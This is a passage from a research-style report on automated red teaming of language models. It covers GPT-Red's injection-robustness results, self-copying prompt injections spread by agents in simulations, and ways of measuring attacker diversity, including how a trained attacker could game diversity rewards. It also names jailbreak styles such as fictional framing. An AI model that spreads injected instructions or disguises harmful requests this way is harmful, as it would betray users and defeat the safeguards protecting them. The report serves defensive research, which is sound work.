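Other laboratories have published less about how attacker and defender develop together. Anthropic reports better figures for Opus 4.6 than for earlier Claude models, particularly for agents that browse the web, but these figures are for finished models and don't isolate the effect of any one training method. Wallace and colleagues group Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini with efforts that used untrained attackers or trained them on narrow goals in few settings. They are describing a competitor's work, however, and Google may have gone further since. GPT-Red is so far the only production system with published results from matching attackers and defenders across the stages of training.

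### Is robustness levelling off?

Robustness on OpenAI's own tests rose until scores nearly reached the maximum. The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted in two older tests of known injections, one using connected services such as email and the other using search and function calls.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
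| Search and function calls | 42.3 | 56.8 | 69.7 | – | 91.0 |

OpenAI dropped both tests by September 2026 because recent models scored too close to 100%. It replaced them with GPT-Red's own attacks, which are now nearly too easy as well. GPT-6 Astra, released that month after further training of the same kind, resisted 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct injections and 99.79% of its indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23% of the indirect ones.

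Results improved less on the outside test than against GPT-Red. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the failure rate under GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's collection, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three, and Astra's figure includes the effect of safeguards. The two tests count success differently, so the factors are only roughly comparable. Still, a gap in this direction would be expected if part of the gain were specific to GPT-Red.

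Some of the gain carries over to other attackers. OpenAI also tested Astra on multi-turn jailbreaks, using held-out attackers that differed a good deal from the training attackers. Astra did better than earlier models, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no clear gain over GPT-5.5 on its own test of this kind.

New attacks are still being found. On 25 September, three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents in simulations wrote the hostile instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick them up. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks. Astra's 99.79% comes from scenarios in which the attacker controls one message, so it doesn't cover attacks that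 spread this way.

Later models have not all kept Astra's level. In October, OpenAI reported 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the test was the same, GPT-6 Sol failed more than ten times as often as Astra and only slightly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's admission of "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the two GPT-6.2 models, which led the company to adjust what they refuse (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Each new model has to learn robustness again, and it can resist one kind of attack less well than its predecessor while resisting another just as well.

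Robustness to GPT-Red and to outside collections of attacks was therefore still rising up to September 2026, and results since then are mixed. It is unknown whether robustness to newly trained attackers is rising. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions new rounds of attacks by the latest internal attackers, but not how much training those attackers needed or how their success compared with GPT-Red's. The compute needed to train a successful attacker can keep rising even when success rates on existing tests are too close to zero to fall much further. If OpenAI trained a new attacker against each release with the same budget and published how long each took to reach a given success rate, the trend would be visible even after the current tests stop being informative.

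## How is the diversity of a set of attackers measured?

Researchers measure the diversity of a set of attackers by comparing the attackers' results, their actions or the text they write. The same attackers may look varied by one measure and repetitive by another. Results matter most to a developer, because an attacker that beats exactly the same defenders as an old one has revealed no new weakness. But comparing results requires a varied set of defenders to test on. Recent studies of language models mostly compare text, which requires only the attacks themselves.

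### Attackers as rows of results

Suppose every attacker plays every defender in a test set. Each attacker then has a row of success rates, one for each defender. In the three-by-three game, the rows of the three attacks are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of all mixtures of such rows the *gamescape*. With attacks 1 and 2 in the pool, the gamescape is the line segment between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its midpoint, (½, ½, 0), is the row of an attacker that tosses a coin to choose between the two attacks. Adding the coin-tossing attacker or a copy of attack 1 leaves the segment unchanged, because the pool could already produce those results. Adding attack 3 turns the segment into a triangle.

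Balduzzi and colleagues study symmetric zero-sum games, where both players choose from the same strategies. They prove that if one population's gamescape contains another's, the first population does at least as well as the second against any third. A larger gamescape is therefore a reasonable goal. Since a gamescape is a shape, one way to measure its size is to count its dimensions, which cannot exceed the rank of the payoff table. Rank is a crude measure, though, because a tiny difference between two rows can add as much to it as a complete one.

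The gamescape also depends on which defences are in the test. If the test includes only defences 1 and 2, attack 3 has the row (0, 0) and looks useless. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a seemingly dominated strategy may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

An attacker that never succeeds can enlarge the gamescape too. Adding the row (0, 0, 0) to attacks 1 and 2 also turns the segment into a triangle. To exclude strategies that merely lose in new ways, Balduzzi and colleagues define *effective diversity*:

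$$d=\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\max(A_{ij},0)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$, and $p$ is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the stored strategies. The score counts only wins between strategies with weight in the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with wins worth 1, three of the nine pairings are wins, so the score is 1/3. If each win is worth 0.1, the score is 1/30.

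Effective diversity can fall when a pool improves. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 0.4. Once this strategy joins the pool, the equilibrium gives it all the weight, so effective diversity drops from 1/3 to zero even though the other three strategies remain in the pool.

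The formula also needs care when attackers and defenders are separate. If $A$ holds success rates and each side uses its own equilibrium mixture, the formula gives the value of the game, because success rates are never negative. The score then measures the pool's strength rather than its variety, so a pool with a single attack that beats every defender would score 1, the highest possible.

### The determinantal score and the Vendi score

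Perez Nieves and colleagues propose a measure that takes every attacker in the pool into account, including those with no weight in the equilibrium. Let $M$ be the table with one row per attacker, and let $L=MM^{\top}$, so each entry of $L$ is the dot product of two attackers' rows. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the box that the rows span. This determinant is zero whenever two attackers have identical rows, so it can't serve as the score itself.

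Instead, they consider drawing a random subset of the attackers, where the probability of each subset is proportional to the determinant of its part of $L$. Subsets of similar attackers are therefore unlikely. The diversity score is the expected size of the subset:

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $L$.

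If two attackers have identical rows of length 1, the empty subset has determinant 1 by convention, each attacker alone has determinant 1, and the pair has determinant 0, so the pair is never drawn. The other three subsets are equally likely, so the expected size is 2/3. The formula gives the same value, since the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Adding a third identical attacker raises the expected size only to 3/4. If the two rows are instead orthogonal, which for success rates means that the attackers beat entirely different defenders, the pair also has determinant 1, so all four subsets are equally likely and the expected size is 1.

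Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, use eigenvalues in another way. They start from a matrix $K$ of similarities between $n$ items, in which each item has similarity 1 to itself, and calculate

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\mu_i\ln\mu_i\Big)$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The result is an effective number of distinct items. It is $n$ if the items have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. With rows of length 1, $L$ can serve as $K$, so both scores apply to the same pools:

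| Attackers in the pool | Determinantal score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two identical | 0.67 | 1 |
| Three identical | 0.75 | 1 |
| Two orthogonal | 1.00 | 2 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal to them | 1.17 | 1.89 |
| 99 identical, one orthogonal to them | 1.49 | 1.06 |

Copies of a single attacker raise the determinantal score towards 1, which is the score of two attackers with nothing in common. These copies don't raise the Vendi score, but it depends on how evenly the pool is split among distinct attackers. Duplicating one of two orthogonal attackers lowers it from 2 to 1.89, and adding one new attacker to 99 copies of an old one barely changes it. That new attacker may be the one the developer most needs to know about, so it makes sense to remove duplicates before calculating a Vendi score.

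Both scores also depend on how the developer prepares the table. Without rescaling, an attacker that always beats 100 defenders has a row of length 10. Two copies of it have a determinantal score of 0.995, almost the same as two attackers that each beat a different single defender. Dividing each row by its length removes this effect of strength. The score is then at most half the rank of the table, provided that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Perez Nieves and colleagues state this bound without the condition, but it can then fail. For example, after rescaling, the two identical attackers above have a rank of 1 and a score of 2/3.

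The scores also depend on how the table records failures. Suppose there are two defenders, and attacker A beats only the first while attacker B beats only the second. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the attackers' rows are orthogonal, so the determinantal score is 1 and the Vendi score is 2. If a failure counts as −1 instead, the rows are exact opposites and the scores fall to 2/3 and 1, the same as for two identical attackers.

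### How much does one new attacker add?

A developer using PSRO adds attackers one at a time and wants to know how much each contributes. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, a different group from the one behind Self-RedTeam, measure this by *response diversity*. It is the squared distance from the new attacker's row $a$ to the nearest point of the existing gamescape:

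$$\min_{\beta}\;\lVert M^{\top}\beta-a\rVert_2^2$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all mixtures of the attackers already in the pool.

If the pool holds attacks 1 and 2, the nearest point to attack 3 is (½, ½, 0), so attack 3's response diversity is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5. A copy of attack 1 and the coin-tossing attacker both score zero, but an attacker that always fails scores 0.5. In training, Liu and colleagues combine this measure with the ordinary reward for winning, which discourages such useless strategies.

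### Which attacks transfer

For language models, a table of results usually comes from a transfer test, in which attacks or attackers developed on one defender face others. Wallace and colleagues' test of GPT-Red on nine defenders was an example. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4.1 and tested them on three models that had played no part in training. They compared them with SEMA, an earlier method that writes all the turns of an attack in advance. These are the percentages of held-out harmful requests on which each attacker succeeded:

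| Attacker | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, one turn | 77.5 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, several turns | 90.8 | 92.5 | 88.3 |
| SEMA | 93.3 | 90.8 | 96.6 |

When rescaled to length 1, the three rows have a Vendi score of about 1.01, so by this measure the pool contains only one distinct attacker. However, each number in the table is an average over many requests. Two attackers that both succeed 90% of the time could fail on different requests, and the table would not show it.

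*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the per-request results of an attack's variants by their *union coverage*, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 40% of requests, union coverage is 40% when they succeed on the same requests and 80% when they have none in common. A large gap between union coverage and the best single variant's success rate shows that the variants complement each other. For image classifiers, the corresponding measure for the defender is union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

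*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) compares attack methods by fine-tuning a model to refuse one method's attacks, then testing another method's attacks on that model. If they still succeed, the second method may have found a new weakness, or it may have found the old one in different words if the defender learned to refuse only particular phrasings. Tseng and colleagues had the same difficulty in Go, where defenders seemed to learn each variation of the cyclic attack separately.

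### Differences in behaviour

A second approach compares what attackers do, whether or not it changes the result. Liu and colleagues describe a strategy $\pi$ by how often it reaches each state $s$ of a game and takes each action $a$ there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)\;\pi(a\mid s)$$

*Behavioural diversity* is the difference between the distribution of states and actions under a new strategy and the distribution under the current equilibrium mixture, with the opponent's mixture held fixed. Both distributions give later steps less weight, using a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Any f-divergence, such as the KL divergence, can measure the difference. In a game with only one move, the measure compares the probabilities of the actions.

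Nobody can calculate the full distribution for a game like Go, so Liu and colleagues estimate novelty indirectly. They train one neural network to predict the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed, on the states and actions that existing strategies produce. The first network's error is larger in unfamiliar situations, so it can serve as a bonus for trying something new.

This approach needs no varied set of defenders, but it can overrate differences that don't matter. In Go, the stalling attacker's opening passes change every later position, so a measure based on visited positions would rate it as very different from the original cyclic attacker, even though the two attacks are much alike. The approach can also underrate differences that matter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a slight change in behaviour can greatly change the reward.

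### Differences in wording and meaning

A language model's attack is a piece of text, so most red-teaming studies measure diversity by comparing texts. The simplest measures are based on repeated words. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. *Self-BLEU* scores each attack with the other attacks as references and averages the results, so a lower value means less repetition.

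*PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 minus self-BLEU as its main diversity score, to match earlier work on automated red teaming. *VERA-V* (2025), a method for attacking models that handle both images and text, reports a self-BLEU of about 0.44 and concludes that its attacker has learned several modes of attack. The score doesn't establish this, because differently worded prompts can use the same mode of attack. For example, "Write a story in which a burglar explains how to pick a lock" and "Compose a tale where a thief describes opening a door without its key" share almost no word sequences, but both hide the request in fiction. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) notes that self-BLEU and similar measures capture only surface variation.

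The usual measure of diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of attacks. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers and is meant to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used this distance to track an attacker during joint training with a defender. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 12 rounds, this average was 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's in all three runs.

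Part of the loss of diversity came from the attacks getting longer. Even before training, long attacks were closer together (about 0.20 apart on average) than short ones (about 0.25). By the end of training, attacks in two of the runs were about twice as long as at the start. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the ratios rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, so diversity had still fallen, but by less than the main measure suggested.

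Measured diversity also depends on which attacks are compared. If an attacker uses one template for a hundred harmful goals, its prompts may be far apart in embedding space because their subjects differ. Comparing attacks only within each goal, as Tava did, avoids this problem. *CoFiBreak* (2026) compares them across goals, but first removes the part of each embedding that represents the goal. A third choice is whether to include failed attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measured only successful attacks and found that those from an untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from its best trained attackers.

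A more basic flaw is that average distance barely increases with new groups of attacks once there are several. Suppose a large sample falls into $m$ equal groups, with identical attacks inside each group and a distance of 1 between groups. The average distance is then $1-1/m$, which rises from 0.50 to 0.75 as two groups become four, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 as 50 become 100. The Vendi score equals $m$, so it doubles in both cases.

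Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on three properties: the number of groups (variety), how evenly the items are spread over them (balance) and how far apart the groups are (disparity). They changed one property at a time and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several measures did better than average distance on all three properties, and graph entropy did best overall. The natural texts in this benchmark were grouped by Wikipedia topic, so the same ranking may not hold for attacks that share a topic but differ in tactics.

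Another option is to count clusters of similar attacks. *Stable-GFlowNet* does this for the successful attacks among 1,024 attempts, with a clustering threshold of 0.7. The count depends on the threshold. Tava defined near-duplicates as attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and found that at most 21% were near-duplicates at the end of training, although the overall spread had shrunk by more than a third.

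### Coverage of categories

A developer can also sort attacks into categories and see how many the pool covers. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system that searches for prompt injections, sorts its successful attacks in three ways: by the harm they cause, by the method of injection and by where the agent encounters the instructions, such as an email or an attachment. For each, it reports two numbers. With $p_k$ as the share of attacks in category $k$ of $K$, they are

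$$1-\sum_k p_k^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

The first, the Gini–Simpson index, is the probability that two attacks drawn at random belong to different categories. The second is the entropy of the categories' shares of the attacks, divided by its maximum. Suppose 91% of the attacks fall into one of ten categories and 1% into each of the others. A simple count would show full coverage, but the Gini–Simpson index is 0.17 and the normalised entropy is 0.22. If the attacks are spread evenly over only five of the ten categories, the index is 0.80, close to its maximum of 0.90, while the normalised entropy is 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. *ASPIRE* reports the index so that a few attacks in rare categories aren't mistaken for diversity, and the entropy to penalise a pool that uses only some of the categories.

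These measures can only detect variety that the categories describe. Tava used seven attack styles, including role play, false claims of authority and hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. The share of successful attacks that used hypothetical framing rose from 14% in the first three updates of the attacker to 63% in the last three. Tava would have labeled a completely new style as the nearest existing one or as "other". Tava also assigned the labels by embedding similarity, so they are not an independent check on the embedding distances.

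### When the measures disagree

Measuring diversity by the text of the attacks can give the opposite answer to measuring it by their results. A hundred differently worded stories may all rely on the defender continuing a piece of fiction. They would score as diverse on self-BLEU, but a defender that learned to recognise the trick would stop them all. Conversely, two long prompts might be identical except that one ends by asking for the answer in Welsh and the other in verse. They would score as near-duplicates, but if safety training had neglected both Welsh and poetry, they would exploit two different weaknesses, and fixing one would leave the other.

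In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained three attackers under different conditions and found that even measures of text can give conflicting results. Embedding spread fell to 55%, 52% and 71% of its original value. The average difference in three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value in every run, even the one with joint training, where more than 80% of late attacks began with the same four words. It changed so little because attacks on the same request shared few three-word sequences to begin with. Self-BLEU also relies on shared word sequences, so it could miss this kind of narrowing too.

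Category coverage even moved in the opposite direction in one of the earlier runs. The attacker used its styles more evenly, which raised the Gini–Simpson index from 0.60 to 0.72, but it varied each style less, so the average distance between attacks of the same style on the same request fell from 0.21 to 0.13. Tava ran each of the three new conditions only once, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the changes are enough to show that one measure can't substitute for another.

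Diversity scores are also a poor guide to how dangerous attacks are. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, gave a diversity score of only 0.17 to the Mousetrap method, which succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2. TreeAttack, which scored high on diversity, succeeded 11% of the time. Rainbow Teaming, which other researchers designed to spread attacks over predefined styles and topics, scored almost zero on diversity because it produced nearly identical prompts for different requests. That may be due to *OpenRT*'s implementation, but it shows that a method can aim for broad coverage and still produce repetitive text.

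### Training an attacker to score well

Any of these measures becomes less reliable once an attacker trains to maximise it. *AutoRISE* (2026) gives its attacking agent a score made up of 60% attack success and 10% each for four other quantities:

- the average embedding distance between prompts
- the share of prompts with a similarity below 0.85 to every prompt from the last three cycles
- the share of harm categories with at least three successes
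- the share of target models with at least one success

The first two measures don't depend on whether the prompts work, so an agent could raise them by adding irrelevant text on varied subjects. The second also compares prompts only with those from recent cycles. An agent that rotated through four sufficiently different sets of prompts would appear completely novel in every cycle, because each set would return just after leaving the comparison window. The requirement of three successes per category is harder to satisfy by accident, but an agent could still meet it by using one trick to request many kinds of harm.

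Measures based on results are harder to inflate with superficial changes, but an attacker can still exploit them. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an algorithm that trains for effective diversity may fill its pool with strategies that each exploit a quirk of one opponent. The gamescape would grow with every addition, even if none of the exploits worked on a defender outside the test set. An attacker could also fail deliberately against some defenders to make its row of results look unusual, if the reward for diversity outweighed the lost successes.

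Making an attacker's choice of words more random doesn't solve the problem either. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker narrowed to a few ways of framing requests, and tried two methods that keep word choice unpredictable. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the randomness stable but didn't change the dominant strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, which requires a way to recognise when two differently worded attacks use the same strategy.

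A developer who rewards one measure should therefore check the result with another that doesn't share its weaknesses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that a Vendi score and an average distance calculated from the same embeddings are expected to agree, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. If the attacker was rewarded for embedding distance, union coverage on defenders it wasn't trained against would be a better check, because irrelevant text can raise coverage only if the attacks succeed on more requests.

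## Does a more diverse set of attackers make the defender more robust?

Sometimes it does, but the gain depends on which kind of diversity the developer rewards and how much it weakens the attackers. In two small games, a moderate reward for diversity cut exploitability by 40% in one and 96% in the other, but in one of these games a large reward was no better than none. Experiments with robot control and language models also suggest that diversity helps, but they changed the number or strength of the attackers at the same time.

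### Why a larger gamescape may not help

Many diversity-seeking versions of PSRO reward strategies that enlarge the gamescape, the set of results that mixtures of the pool can produce. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the pool.

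Their counterexample, slightly simplified here, is a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The defender chooses rock, paper or scissors. The attacker can choose any of these or a strong version of each, which also beats the ordinary version of the same object. A win for the attacker counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The attacker's pool holds ordinary scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The developer has tested these attacks only against rock and paper, and is considering two more attacks.

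| Attack | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pool:** scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pool:** strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Pool:** strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Candidate:** strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Candidate:** coin toss between rock and strong rock | ½ | −1 | 1 |

In the tests so far, strong scissors has the same results as ordinary scissors, so adding it doesn't enlarge the gamescape. Adding the coin toss does enlarge it, because the only stored attack that always loses to paper also always beats rock. A developer who wants a larger gamescape would therefore add the coin toss, but this achieves nothing because strong rock does at least as well against every defence.

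The best defence against the resulting pool plays rock 20% of the time and paper and scissors 40% each. It concedes an average of 0.2 to the pool, but strong scissors would score 0.6 against it. If the developer had added strong scissors instead, the best defence would have played all three equally often, which concedes at most 1/3 to any attack.

Yao and colleagues' remedy is to compare the strategies themselves instead of their results. Each new strategy solves

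$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in H}\mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi')\Big]$$

where $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is its payoff against the opponent's current mixture, $H$ is the set of all mixtures of the player's stored strategies, and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity. The distance is the average KL divergence between two strategies' action probabilities at the decision points that come up in play. Enlarging $H$ can never raise population exploitability. Yao and colleagues also prove that if each solution is exact, $H$ stops growing only when the pool contains an equilibrium of the full game.

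However, the remedy doesn't settle the choice in the example. Both candidates lie outside $H$ because the pool contains neither strong scissors nor ordinary rock, so the diversity term also rewards the useless coin toss. Enlarging $H$ doesn't make the pool worse, but it may not improve it. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

### Why the diversity bonus has to fade

Perez Nieves and colleagues added a diversity bonus to fictitious play. In each round, a player chooses the strategy that maximises the sum of its payoff against the opponent's average play and $\tau$ times the determinantal score of the pool with that strategy added. They prove that if $\tau$ shrinks to zero, this process converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as ordinary fictitious play does.

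The condition is easy to explain. Let $\pi^*$ be the true best response, $\pi$ the strategy the player chooses and $D$ the diversity score. Since the player prefers $\pi$ once the bonus is included,

$$u(\pi^*)-u(\pi)\;\le\;\tau\,\big[D(\pi)-D(\pi^*)\big].$$

If the scores differ by at most 3 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the player may give up as much as 0.3 in every round. If the bonus stays constant, these losses keep adding to the average and exploitability may never reach zero, whereas if the bonus shrinks to zero, the choices become best responses in the limit. The convergence result of Ma and colleagues for language models also requires a shrinking bonus.

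In PSRO the diversity bonus can stay constant because it affects only which strategies enter the pool, and the meta-solver can later give a poor addition no weight. But a diversity-seeking rule can stop PSRO too early. Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified PSRO to increase effective diversity by encouraging players to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe how it fails in a four-strategy version of rock-paper-scissors. If it starts from rock, it adds paper and scissors, then stops without finding the fourth strategy, which beats the other three.

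### Exploitability with and without a diversity reward

Yao and colleagues ran the cleanest test of diversity by varying $\lambda$ in their algorithm. They used Leduc poker and a game in which each player picks a point on a plane with seven evenly spaced hills. The point's height on each hill determines how much weight the player puts on one of seven options. Some of these options beat one another in cycles, so a player has to explore all the hills. The table gives the exploitability of the final population.

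| Weight on diversity | Seven hills | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.409 | 0.590 |
| 0.1 | – | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | – | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.029 | – |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.043 | – |
| 50 | 0.082 | – |

A moderate weight on the diversity term helped a lot in both games. In Leduc poker, a weight of 5 removed the whole benefit, while on the hills even a weight of 50 was much better than none. The best weight depends on the game, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it. Calculating the diversity term took only 7.9% of the running time in Leduc poker.

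Exploitability accounts for every possible opponent, so this test is stricter than any test with a fresh attacker. Only the weight changed, so a larger number of strategies probably does not explain the gain. Stronger strategies are harder to rule out as an explanation, because a diversity bonus encourages a learning algorithm to explore, which may help it find better responses as well as more varied ones.

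Liu and colleagues, who proposed response and behavioural diversity, got a less favourable result in a similar game of hills. Ordinary PSRO had an exploitability of 0.547. Training several responses in parallel, with no diversity reward, lowered it to 0.132. Adding both diversity terms to the parallel version left exploitability almost unchanged at 0.133, and adding only the behavioural term raised it to 0.411. The population that explored the hills most widely was no less exploitable than the parallel baseline. Parallel training may already have supplied most of the variety the game required.

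Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is the wrong measure here because it evaluates only one mixture of the population, which may not be the best one. They prefer population effectivity, the payoff that the best mixture guarantees against any opponent. Using both diversity terms together improved the estimated population effectivity only slightly, from −0.125 to −0.122.

The estimate also depended heavily on how strong the test opponents were, meaning how hard they had searched. The parallel baseline's effectivity fell from 0.402 against the weakest opponents, an apparently comfortable win, to −0.125 against the strongest, an apparent loss. This difference was far larger than the effect of the diversity terms.

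Perez Nieves and colleagues tested a diversity-based method in a game built from 888 StarCraft players trained in earlier research. It had the lowest exploitability of the methods they compared and used fewer than 50 of the players.

### One adversary or several in robot control

Two early experiments varied the number of attackers. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary disturbed each action by up to a quarter of the robot's largest action.

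They illustrate the problem with a robot walking east. If a single adversary always blows wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, if the robot leans one way, another adversary can exploit it. The method draws one adversary at random for each training run and has no explicit reward for diversity. The adversaries differ only because they start from different random weights and learn from different runs.

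For the main test, Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction of different parts of the simulation. The table gives the average reward over eight such changes. The last column is for robots trained with random friction and mass instead of an adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
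| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training with several adversaries helped most on Hopper and hardly at all on Ant. On Hopper, three adversaries raised the reward from about 1,150 to about 2,200 on five of the eight changes. The larger population did not fix the failures on the other three changes, where robots trained with one or three adversaries scored only 490 to 610, while those trained with random friction and mass scored about 1,700.

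Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained with three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. However, each robot was tested against adversaries from runs with the same number of adversaries as its own. Each adversary in a group of three had only about a third as much practice, so the robots trained with three may have faced weaker adversaries. None of the adversaries from other runs had trained against the finished robot, so they weren't fresh attackers.

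Larger populations of adversaries used the same total number of simulated steps as smaller ones and took no longer to run, so extra training doesn't explain the gains. But Vinitsky and colleagues changed the number of adversaries without measuring their diversity. They acknowledge that a larger population may help simply because at least one member is more likely to be strong.

### Population size and fresh attackers

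In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) used a better test by training a defender against a population of opponents, freezing the defender, and then training new attackers against it. They gave every opponent as many training steps as the defender so that opponents in larger populations wouldn't be weaker. Training with $n$ opponents therefore took $n+1$ times as many steps as ordinary self-play.

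One of their games was a zero-sum version of the laser tag game Lanctot and colleagues had used. On average, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to outperform a self-play defender that had trained for 25 million. Another defender trained with 80 opponents and used 81 times as much training, and the attacker needed almost twice as many steps to outperform it. The attack's compute fell from somewhat under 60% of the defence's compute to about 1.5%, by the measure Tseng and colleagues used for Go.

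The results were noisy, and some defenders trained only by self-play were hard to beat. Protection generally increased as the population grew from 20 to 40, 60 and 80, but each increase helped less. Attackers that kept training eventually outperformed even the defenders trained with populations.

Two opponents were enough in the other game, Simple Push, where only one player knows the location of the target to be reached. Defenders trained with 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents were about equally robust, and a new attacker had to train for at least as long as the defender to outperform it. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag allows more variation. They don't measure the opponents' diversity, so their results are about population size and leave open whether a smaller population of deliberately varied opponents would work as well.

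### Training language models on more varied attacks

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for language models. It starts with an attacker trained as a GFlowNet, meaning it is trained to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of only the highest-scoring ones. Even this attacker tended to settle on easy weaknesses. In one set of examples, all three of its prompts asked how to find out where somebody lives.

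Active Attacks periodically trains the defender to refuse the prompts found so far, then returns the attacker to its original weights. Because the old prompts no longer earn much reward, the reset attacker has to find different ones. The developer then trains a final defender on the prompts from all the rounds. Yun and colleagues did this for four small open models and compared the results with those from other ways of collecting attacks. The defence rate is the share of test attacks that didn't produce a harmful answer.

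| Source of the training attacks | Average defence rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm | 81.5% |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The novelty bonus made little visible difference, since the gap between the second and third rows is smaller than the variation between runs. The two GFlowNet methods did better, and Yun and colleagues tested each one's attacks on the other's defender. The active method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the ordinary GFlowNet defender, while the ordinary method's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the active method's defender. The active method took only 6% more computation.

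This is strong evidence that the active method collects better training data, but variety is only one possible reason. Its later attackers faced a defender that had already learned to refuse the easy prompts, so their attacks were probably harder as well as more varied. The test also reused existing attackers, neither of which had trained against the other method's finished defender. The cross-test in *Stable-GFlowNet* has the same limitation.

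To isolate the effect of diversity, a developer could build two sets of attacks that have the same size and the same success rate against the original model, but differ in how many strategies they use. The developer would train a copy of the model on each set, then train new attackers against both copies with the same budget. None of these studies ran that comparison.

### Fewer strong attackers or many different ones?

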